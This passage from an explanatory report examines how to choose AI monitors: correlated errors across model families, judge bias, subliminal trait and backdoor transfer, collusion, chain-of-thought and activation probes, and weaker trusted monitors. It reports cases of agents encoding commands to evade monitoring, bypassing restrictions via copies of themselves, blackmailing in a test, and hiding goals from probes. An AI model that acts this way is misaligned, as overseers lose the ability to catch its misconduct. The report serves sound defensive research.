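For example, suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

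CAPA equals the error correlation r when two monitors give yes-or-no verdicts on a set of harmful acts and have the same miss rate. Suppose each monitor misses a share p of the acts, and J is the share that both miss. Their observed agreement is 1 − 2p + 2J and their chance agreement is 1 − 2p + 2p², so CAPA is (J − p²) / (p − p²), which is r. With more than two possible answers, CAPA and r can differ, because CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

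Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group that came from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA values, which supports Kim and colleagues' finding. But both teams assumed that all wrong answers are equally tempting, so their results may partly reflect some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

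### Judges that favour similar models

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. Earlier studies found that such judges favour their own output, so the usual precaution is to choose a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this precaution is enough, using nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

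All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The similar models may simply have been better, but correlations of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

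Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler test. They took the most accurate model from each company on HELM and used its answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

This can happen even if the judge does not favor related models. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will accept it from any model, and models from the judge's own family are more likely to give that answer. The reviewer in the login example approved the default key for the same reason. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake, because it may raise a false alarm about a correct solution that it does not understand.

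Goel and colleagues found a correlation, and they point out that proving the cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse. All nine judges were open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from a generation that developers have since replaced, and the effect tended to be weaker in the larger ones. Even so, the experiment shows that a judge from a different family is not necessarily impartial, because the marks correlated with similarity across families as well as within them.

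### What a model with different errors can add

The third premise holds up well when the errors do differ. Goel and colleagues studied training in which a larger model learns from examples labeled by a small one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two models' errors were less similar. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

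A weaker model can contain knowledge that a stronger one lacks. The small model correctly answered some questions that the large model still got wrong after training on the correct labels. When the large model was trained on the small model's labels instead, it answered 42 per cent of these questions correctly.

In a test by the security company Echo, three developers' models found mostly different flaws in the same code, which is further evidence that models from different families fail differently. But models have many more chances to differ when searching a large codebase than when judging a single action. Two reviewers may find different bugs in 10,000 lines of code and still both approve the same default key when an agent presents it to them. In Ron and colleagues' repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment, programs written by different companies' agents did often fail on exactly the same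 inputs.

### Choosing a monitor by measurement

The developer's name is a poor guide to how different two models are, so an operator could measure the difference before pairing them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) developed a method that needs only samples of the models' writing. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model, about 190,000 in all.

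To compare the answers, Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two answers contain similar patterns, they take up less space when the program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined end to end, the distance between them is:

distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

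Texts also compress well together when all they share is how often they use each character. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer, repeated the calculation, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could predict. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text.

They then tested whether this distance predicts shared failures on ten sets of questions they hadn't used to measure it. For each of the 703 possible pairs of 38 models, they took the cases in which at least one of the two was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance using each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models agreed on the same wrong answer to each question. This correction addresses much of the problem of tempting wrong answers in the two earlier studies.

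The corrected rate of shared failure averaged 0.167 among the least different pairs and 0.086, about half that, among the most different pairs. When the researchers instead ranked the pairs by how much the content of their answers differed, the rate hardly changed, from 0.141 at one end of the ranking to 0.139 at the other. An operator who reads a few answers from two models and finds that they express different ideas therefore learns little about whether the models will fail together.

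The measure is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for predicting how a particular pair will behave. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216, so distance accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in rank. The relationship was negative on all ten sets of questions but clearly different from zero on only four. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou leave open whether a group of models chosen this way performs better than one chosen at random.

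### Three forecasters with similar errors

Spiro's study reports the strongest correlation. In it, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between each pair of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. If three monitors' suspicion scores had errors this correlated, averaging the scores would be worth about 1.2 independent monitors. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, but removing the questions where this seemed likely left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

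Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". The comparison is unsound because the human forecasters were in another study and did not answer these 568 questions, and because Spiro's measure of error can produce a high correlation between forecasters who share no misjudgements.

Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Part of that error is luck, because if an event with a 20 per cent chance happens, everyone who correctly gave it 20 per cent has the same large error.

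Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if the forecasters share no blind spot. Suppose every event has a true chance of either 20 or 80 per cent, and each forecaster misjudges that chance by 20 percentage points, up or down at random and independently of the other. Luck in how events turn out adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, to the variance of each forecaster's error, and misjudgement adds 0.2², or 0.04. Only the luck is common to both, so the correlation between their errors is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 0.8, which is higher than the average for the three models.

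Luck probably doesn't explain all of Spiro's result, though. The models' Brier scores (their average squared errors) were between 0.161 and 0.183, while the combined forecasts of Metaculus users scored 0.084. Even if the users' error were entirely bad luck, luck would account for only about half of the models' squared error and would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5. The rest must come from misjudgements the models shared or information they all lacked. Metaculus users could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models' prompt contained only the question and some background. A model from a fourth developer, given the same prompt, would have lacked the same news.

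The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared bias. On average, the three models overestimated the probability that an event would happen by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Bad luck on individual questions should mostly cancel out over 568 questions, so the bias seems to be real in all three models. A fair comparison with people would need individual forecasts on the same questions, made with the same information.

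### From wrong answers to missed misconduct

All four studies measured wrong answers, ratings or forecasts. None gave monitors a set of harmful acts and counted how many they missed. Benchmark errors are therefore a proxy for missed misconduct, and the real error correlation between two monitors could be higher or lower than these figures.

Models could share fewer errors when monitoring than they do on benchmarks, because many benchmark questions test knowledge that has little to do with monitoring. Two models that believe the same false statement about astronomy may differ in how readily they notice that an agent has deleted a log. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same tempting wrong answers, whereas a monitor has to work out what might be wrong.

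The overlap in errors could be higher for monitors than on benchmarks because a monitor usually has only two verdicts. Kim and colleagues do not count two different wrong answers as agreement, but two monitors that pass a harmful act for different reasons have both missed it. An agent can also choose its acts, whereas benchmark questions are fixed in advance.

An operator can measure r directly on examples of misconduct instead of relying on the proxy. The examples should include acts by the system that the monitors will check, because a monitor may do well on one model's misconduct and badly on another's. Until then, the benchmark studies are a good reason not to assume that monitors from two developers are independent, but the operator cannot use them to estimate the joint miss rate.

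### Traits that pass between related models

Besides the risk of shared mistakes, another reason to avoid a monitor from the agent's own model family is that it may share the agent's aims and cover for it. Those aims could come from training the two models had in common, or one model could pick them up from the other.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a way the second possibility can happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on these sequences, which contain no mention of cats. When they later ask for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also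 in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

The transfer seemed to require that teacher and student share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation. If the student starts from the same internal settings as the teacher, training it on anything the teacher writes will, under certain conditions, move it towards the teacher as a whole, including in traits unrelated to the text. A student with different starting settings would not move in that direction.

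Some later experiments also found that traits did not pass between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then used its answers to unrelated questions to train other models. A second copy of the Qwen model became better at counting letters, but a Nemotron model, from another family, scored 9.8 per cent before the training and 9.5 per cent after it. The Nemotron model could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

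In other experiments, traits crossed between families, but much more weakly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a transfer when a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student. This happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model and in 14 per cent when Pythia was paired with OLMo. In these successful runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points within the same Pythia model and 2.5 points between the two families.

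Traits can transfer between models that don't share a base model, although sharing one makes transfer much stronger. Ordinary prose may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two studies that suggest this, one of which found that traits passed between families through prose.

These results matter most when a developer trains a monitor on the output of the system it will check. Developers often make small, cheap models by training them on a larger model's output, a method called distillation, and these models are tempting to use as monitors. If the larger model has an unwanted trait, the smaller one may inherit it even after a filter has removed every visible sign of that trait from the training data. Choosing a monitor with a different base model greatly reduces this risk, and keeping the monitored system's output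 out of the monitor's training data reduces it further.

Animal preferences are much simpler than a plan to deceive an operator, and none of these experiments shows a monitor learning to protect the model that trained it. However, *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, can pass between models this way.

### Making collusion harder

Even without a shared trait, two capable systems might collude because both would gain from it. Many AI safety researchers have assumed that highly capable systems would inevitably collude, which would make any arrangement of AI monitors useless. Since at least 2022, others have argued that operators can prevent this by making the systems varied enough.

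They argue that people or machines collude more easily when there are only a few of them, they have similar histories and aims, and they can communicate freely. Collusion is also easier when they deal with each other repeatedly, can observe each other's choices, and all know that these conditions hold. An operator can change most of these conditions by using several monitors with different training and tasks, rewarding some of them for exposing the others' mistakes, restricting the messages that pass between them, and giving each monitor its cases one at a time with no memory of earlier ones. Many of these measures also improve the quality of the checks.

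The difficulty of a plot also depends on how the operator combines the monitors' verdicts. With five monitors, a plot needs all five to stay silent if any single alarm stops an act, but only three if the operator follows the majority. Adding monitors does not automatically make a plot harder. Critics of the argument note that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily find enough allies in a large one.

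The main objection is that this kind of variety would not stop systems much more intelligent than their operators from colluding. Such systems would not need the same aims, as long as each preferred a share of a joint success to the outcome its operators want. They might not need to communicate either, if each could work out what the others were likely to decide. Supporters reply that they need only one arrangement of systems that works, so the objection would have to hold for every possible arrangement. They add that a capable system would realise that its partners might expose it.

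Neither side has tested its claims on systems as capable as the ones they are arguing about. Even people convinced by the argument for variety tend to limit it to large, carefully designed groups, and some of them expect two systems with no others involved to collude as they become more capable. A coding agent and its single monitor are such a pair, and choosing the monitor from another family removes the similarity between them without adding any more systems.

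### OpenAI's use of its own model

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Critics were concerned that a model with hidden aims might not report a copy of itself.

An OpenAI researcher agreed that the company needs to watch for collusion, but defended the choice. Most of the misconduct the company had seen came from agents too eager to complete their task, not from hidden long-term plans, and a more capable monitor is worth having for that kind of problem. OpenAI also checks each agent's work several times with different monitors, including older models.

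The results support this defence for ordinary misconduct. The monitor caught agents that had encoded commands to get past monitoring, and agents that had called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. It also flagged every case that employees had reported independently, so it does not routinely fail to report misconduct by related models. But OpenAI's statement that it had found no scheming or sabotage is much weaker evidence, because a monitor colluding with the agents would have produced the same result.

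For ordinary mistakes, an outside model might add little to the older OpenAI models already in use. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, after a regression controlled for accuracy. The case for an outside model is stronger for protection against inherited traits and collusion, where sharing a base model matters much more. OpenAI could add an outside model to its existing monitors for that protection and still keep the capability of its own models.

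## Reading a model's internals as well as its behaviour

Monitors from different developers usually read the same transcript. An operator with access to the model itself can also examine the numbers the model computes as it works, which gives a monitor another source of evidence.

There are three kinds of evidence about what an AI agent is doing. The first is its actions and outputs, including the commands it runs, the files it changes and the answers it gives. The second is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down beforehand. The third is its activations, the numbers that each layer of the model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) as it chooses the next one. In the login example, the agent's output shows the default key but not whether the agent knew the key was unsafe. The chain of thought may show this, and if it doesn't, the activations still might.

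### What the reasoning text leaves out

A model's reasoning often reveals what its answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on open-weight models that received misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed them. In 11.8 per cent of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

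Chain-of-thought monitoring works partly because models have little control over how they write their reasoning. Researchers at New York University, OpenAI and elsewhere gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 rules such as avoiding a particular word. The model followed the rules 61.9 per cent of the time in its answers but only 2.7 per cent of the time in its reasoning.

Training can weaken this protection. A team from the University of Canterbury and Google DeepMind fine-tuned the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on documents about a monitor that reads reasoning. On one task, the model's rate of undetected deception rose from 1.7 to 25.7 per cent. The documents spelled out how to avoid the monitor, and the effect shrank sharply when the researchers mixed in other text, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

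Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points to numerous incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on a frontier model's chain of thought. It adds that models can do more and more without writing any reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that a monitor was less able to detect misconduct from the model's reasoning. The absence of an admission in the chain of thought is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though an admission is still strong evidence of misconduct.

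### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool for monitoring activations is a linear probe. To build one that detects deception, a developer first collects transcripts and labels each one 1 if it contains deception and 0 if it does not. The developer then runs every transcript through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, often near the middle. The activations for each token form a vector x of several thousand numbers.

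The probe consists of a weight vector w, which has one weight for each number in x, and a constant b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds b:

z = w · x + b

A standard formula then turns z into a score p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for the examples labelled 1 and close to 0 for the rest. The model itself does not change. If each vector had only two numbers, with x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then z would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82.

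Finally, the developer chooses a threshold using examples the probe was not trained on. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent, the developer picks the score that only 1 per cent of the honest examples exceed. The probe then scores the activations while the model works and flags any that score above the threshold.

Reading a model's activations with a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

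A transcript has many tokens, so the developer must also decide how to combine their scores. Averaging fails when the harmful part is short. If 20 tokens each have a z of 5 and 10,000 others have a z of −1, the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where they test probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. A more elaborate probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, missed 3 per cent.

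### What a probe is independent of

A probe can detect lies without relying on the model's wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, showed this with versions of an open-weight Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. The transcripts had the same structure, and the researchers removed the reasoning, so no text monitor, whichever developer built it, could have told the lies from the honest denials. A probe flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

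The probe does depend on what the model represents internally. Another Qwen version promoted a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials. When the instructions identified a free user, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may not "believe" it has the goal. This is a serious gap because an auditor might test the model only in its harmless role.

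Small models may not represent deception clearly enough for a probe to find it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions of those models trained for reasoning. *Caught in the Act* also reports between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that encode deception. A linear probe measures only one direction, so a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss another.

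A probe also depends on its training labels, which a language model often writes. Anthropic trained its probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on labels from a text classifier that was itself a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier mistakes a certain kind of dangerous request for a harmless one, the probe can learn the same mistake, even though the classifier reads text and the probe reads activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that developers also have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. They then have to collect training examples of each.

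### From early deception probes to agents

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on strategic deception absent from the training data. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

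Some later probes did worse than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on four models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the average probe score fell to 0.376, even though the training had never involved the probe.

A score far below 0.5 suggests that a probe has found a real signal but its output is reversed. If the model tells the truth in every training example, the probe may learn to detect what the model will say instead of what is true. It will then score a lie as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* supports this explanation. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000 in tests where probes trained only on compliant examples scored near zero. The model still represented the truth, and the second group of probes failed because of their training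 examples.

If a developer trains a model against a probe, the model may learn to hide the signal the probe detects instead of changing its behaviour.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to avoid narrow training examples by using 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half contained a statement the model should have known was false. In many of the 163,016 transcripts, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" after a true or false answer, and the assistant replies yes or no.

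The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents that were doing an ordinary task, some of which had also been told to carry out a hidden one. After each step, they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user had not requested. They filled in the agent's answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two. For comparison, they had language models read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, and rate how suspicious each step was.

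In one set of tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. In another, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, but AUROC covers every possible threshold. An operator who checks every step of every agent can tolerate only a very low rate of false alarms. When false alarms were held to 1 per cent, the best probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task had begun than a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

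The comparison favours the probes in several ways. The researchers picked the best of four probe designs after seeing the results, and set each threshold on the test data. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many requests. None of the text monitors could read the agent's reasoning, so the results do not show that probes are better than chain-of-thought monitoring.

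### Whether probes and text monitors miss different cases

A gap of 25 percentage points implies that the two kinds of monitor miss different steps, because at least a quarter of the harmful steps must be ones that the probe caught and the Kimi K3 monitor missed.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly, in a system that protects Anthropic's models from misuse. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from a model. Three monitors scored every exchange: a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a text classifier about a third the size of the Haiku one. The Haiku classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the smaller classifier's. Averaging the Haiku classifier's score with the probe's also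 let through substantially fewer attacks than averaging it with the smaller classifier's.

All three monitors learned from the same kind of data, so some of the probe's independence probably comes from using different evidence. But the probe alone also performed better than the smaller text classifier, which would make it more useful in combination with another monitor even if its errors weren't independent. A rank correlation across all the scores also differs from the error correlation r in the earlier formula, which depends only on which attacks each monitor misses.

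Google DeepMind's results show where the two kinds of monitor differ. Kramár and colleagues gave the same cyberattack requests to their chosen probe and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and gave a verdict. The probe used Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, so both monitors depended on the same model.

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
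| Request hidden in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards) | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request that emerges over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Request disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash missed 8.7 per cent of the known jailbreaks and the probe missed 2.4 per cent, so the probe must have caught at least 72 per cent of the ones that Flash missed. Flash did better on requests disguised as stories, where it must have caught at least half of the probe's misses. These results fit Littlewood and Miller's model, in which cases that are hard for one method can be easy for another. The two monitors missed equal shares of the short requests, but this is less informative because they could have missed exactly the same requests or entirely different ones.

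Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on a blind spot that whole groups of models share. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, even when they have the information to answer correctly. The researchers assume that text monitors built on such models would not flag these answers. On all but the smallest of the models they tested, every probe design distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test used only answers that an outside judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which made the task easier. The result is still relevant to a company whose available monitors all share this blind spot, provided that the model being checked has the information to answer correctly.

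### Cost and the decision to pass a case on

Anthropic combined a probe with a text classifier in a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe's z at 0.55 and the classifier's equivalent value at 0.45. During a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design in which a language model read every exchange.

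The evidence that this system is also harder to defeat is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier system with two text classifiers. At the earlier rate, attackers would be expected to find about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one does not show a clear improvement.

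Google DeepMind's design uses two thresholds. The probe decides a case when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides only the cases in between. When the probe passed 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

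In both designs, the language model never examines an attack that the probe gives a very low score, even if the language model would have caught it. Both systems also monitor for misuse by people, where the user, not the model, is trying to evade the monitor. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether these systems would catch a model that is concealing its own misconduct.

### Reading activations without labels

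In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to read a model's activations without first choosing concepts or labelling examples. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in each layer's activations for every token in the model's vocabulary. It calculates these directions from how small changes to the activations affect the model's later output, averaged over 1,000 texts. When the activations point strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is more likely to output "spider" later.

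The researchers call these concepts verbalizable representations, because the model could put them into words. In the middle layers, about 25 are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. But the model uses them in its reasoning. The researchers asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from eight to six. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such replacements redirected between 54 and 70 per cent of the answers.

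The method can reveal plans or suspicions that do not appear in the model's text. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the activations even during harmless coding requests. In a test that gave a model an opportunity to blackmail someone, "leverage" and "fake" appeared in the activations before the model wrote anything.

Someone still has to interpret the words. "Fake" could mean that the model is planning a deception or that it suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the second explanation seems likely. The model never blackmailed anyone in the original runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs after the researchers removed 28 directions associated with recognising tests. An operator who had read only the original transcripts might have concluded that the model would not resort to blackmail.

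Anthropic acknowledges that a model might carry out thoroughly practised misconduct without using these representations, much as people do familiar tasks without thinking about them. The lens also misses concepts that don't fit into a single token.

Another Anthropic method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in whole sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in seven evaluations where it had never said so. But the descriptions sometimes include invented details. Because both copies start out as the model under examination, the copy that writes the descriptions may also lack concepts that the model lacks.

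### When better questions reveal more

Access to a model's internals does not always help an investigator find what is wrong with it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny having it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

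The three best tools did not need access to the model's activations. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts for techniques such as writing the start of the model's answer or asking it to write the user's next message. With one of these tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.6 to 58.0 per cent of runs. Tools that used activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the versions that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on versions trained with example conversations. A tool that altered the activations to make the model more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

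The activations may still have contained the relevant information. The prompting techniques got most of their advantage from a helper, which the tools that used activations did not have. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. Several of the activation tools also read activations from only 50 general prompts, which might never have triggered the hidden behaviour. The investigator also failed to follow up useful clues, such as a pattern related to programming competitions that one tool found in a model that cheated on coding tests.

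Auditing also differs from monitoring. An auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour and can question the model for as long as the budget allows, whereas a monitor looks for known kinds of misconduct in work already under way. Still, Sheshadri and colleagues make a good case that a company planning to audit a model before release should start by improving the questions it asks.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes from several earlier studies that access to internals helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript already shows the answer. If an agent openly deletes a log, for example, a text monitor can notice it without seeing activations. The paper describes measuring what a probe adds by running the same monitor with and without the probe's scores and comparing the results. An operator could do this on examples of misconduct by its own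 agents and count how many the monitor catches only with the probe's scores.

A model's internals provide different evidence from its behaviour, but both come from the same model. If the coding agent left the default key in place because it had never learned that such keys are dangerous, it was not deceiving anyone, so a deception probe would have nothing to detect. A probe for insecure code might catch the key, but only if its labels mark default keys as unsafe and the model's activations differ between default keys and safe ones.

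## Weaker models as monitors

A capable language model used as a monitor could notice an agent's misconduct and choose not to report it. Using a model with different training makes this less likely, but the operator still can't reliably determine the monitor's aims. The alternative is to use a model too weak to hide a decision not to report misconduct.

### Trust based on inability

A weaker trusted model is a less capable model that an operator uses as a monitor because the operator judges it unable to deceive its users strategically. The operator can trust it even if its aims are as bad as those of the agent it monitors, provided it lacks the skill to pursue them unnoticed.

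To cover for an agent, a monitor would have to understand what the agent was doing, see that its silence would help, distinguish real cases from tests the operator had planted, and keep the plan out of its written reasoning. But the deception itself takes little work, because the monitor only has to give a harmful act a low suspicion score, while an agent that sabotages a program has to write code that runs. A model could therefore be too weak to carry out sabotage and still be able to cover for it, so the operator has to judge what it can do as a monitor.

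Many companies use small models as monitors simply to save money, not because the models may be too weak to deceive anyone. A low price is poor evidence of that weakness, because a new small model can be both cheaper and more capable than an old large one.

Being weaker and coming from another model family are also separate properties. A rival developer's best model was trained differently but may be just as able to deceive as the agent. An older model from the agent's own family may be too weak to deceive, but it probably learned from much of the same text and picked up many of the same habits. In the login example, it could approve the default key without any deception. If the developer trained it on the stronger model's output, it may also have inherited some of that model's traits.

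### Accuracy against independence

On benchmarks, accurate models share more of their errors, so a weaker monitor may overlap less with a strong one. It also misses more. To compare the two effects, an operator needs a version of the earlier formula for monitors with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a company's existing check misses 20 per cent of harmful acts, and the company can afford one more monitor. One candidate is a strong model related to the existing check. It misses only 10 per cent of harmful acts, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the check's, so both miss 0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.09), or 8 per cent, of harmful acts. The other candidate is a weaker model that misses 25 per cent, independently of the check, so both miss 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent.

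The weaker model is the better choice here, even though it misses two and a half times as many acts overall, because the new monitor only helps with acts that the existing check misses. The weaker model misses 25 per cent of those acts, and the strong model misses 40 per cent.

This advantage is fragile. It disappears if the weaker model's miss rate rises to 40 per cent, which brings the joint miss rate to 8 per cent. It also disappears if the weaker model's miss rate stays at 25 per cent but its misses have a correlation of about 0.17 with those of the existing check. Uneven difficulty could easily produce a correlation that small, since it alone produced one of 0.64 in the earlier example. In the worst case, the weaker model misses everything the existing check misses, plus some easier acts, so adding it catches nothing new.

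The comparison is also fair only if both monitors raise the same number of false alarms, because even a weak monitor can get a low miss rate by flagging much of what it reads.

### What happens as the gap widens

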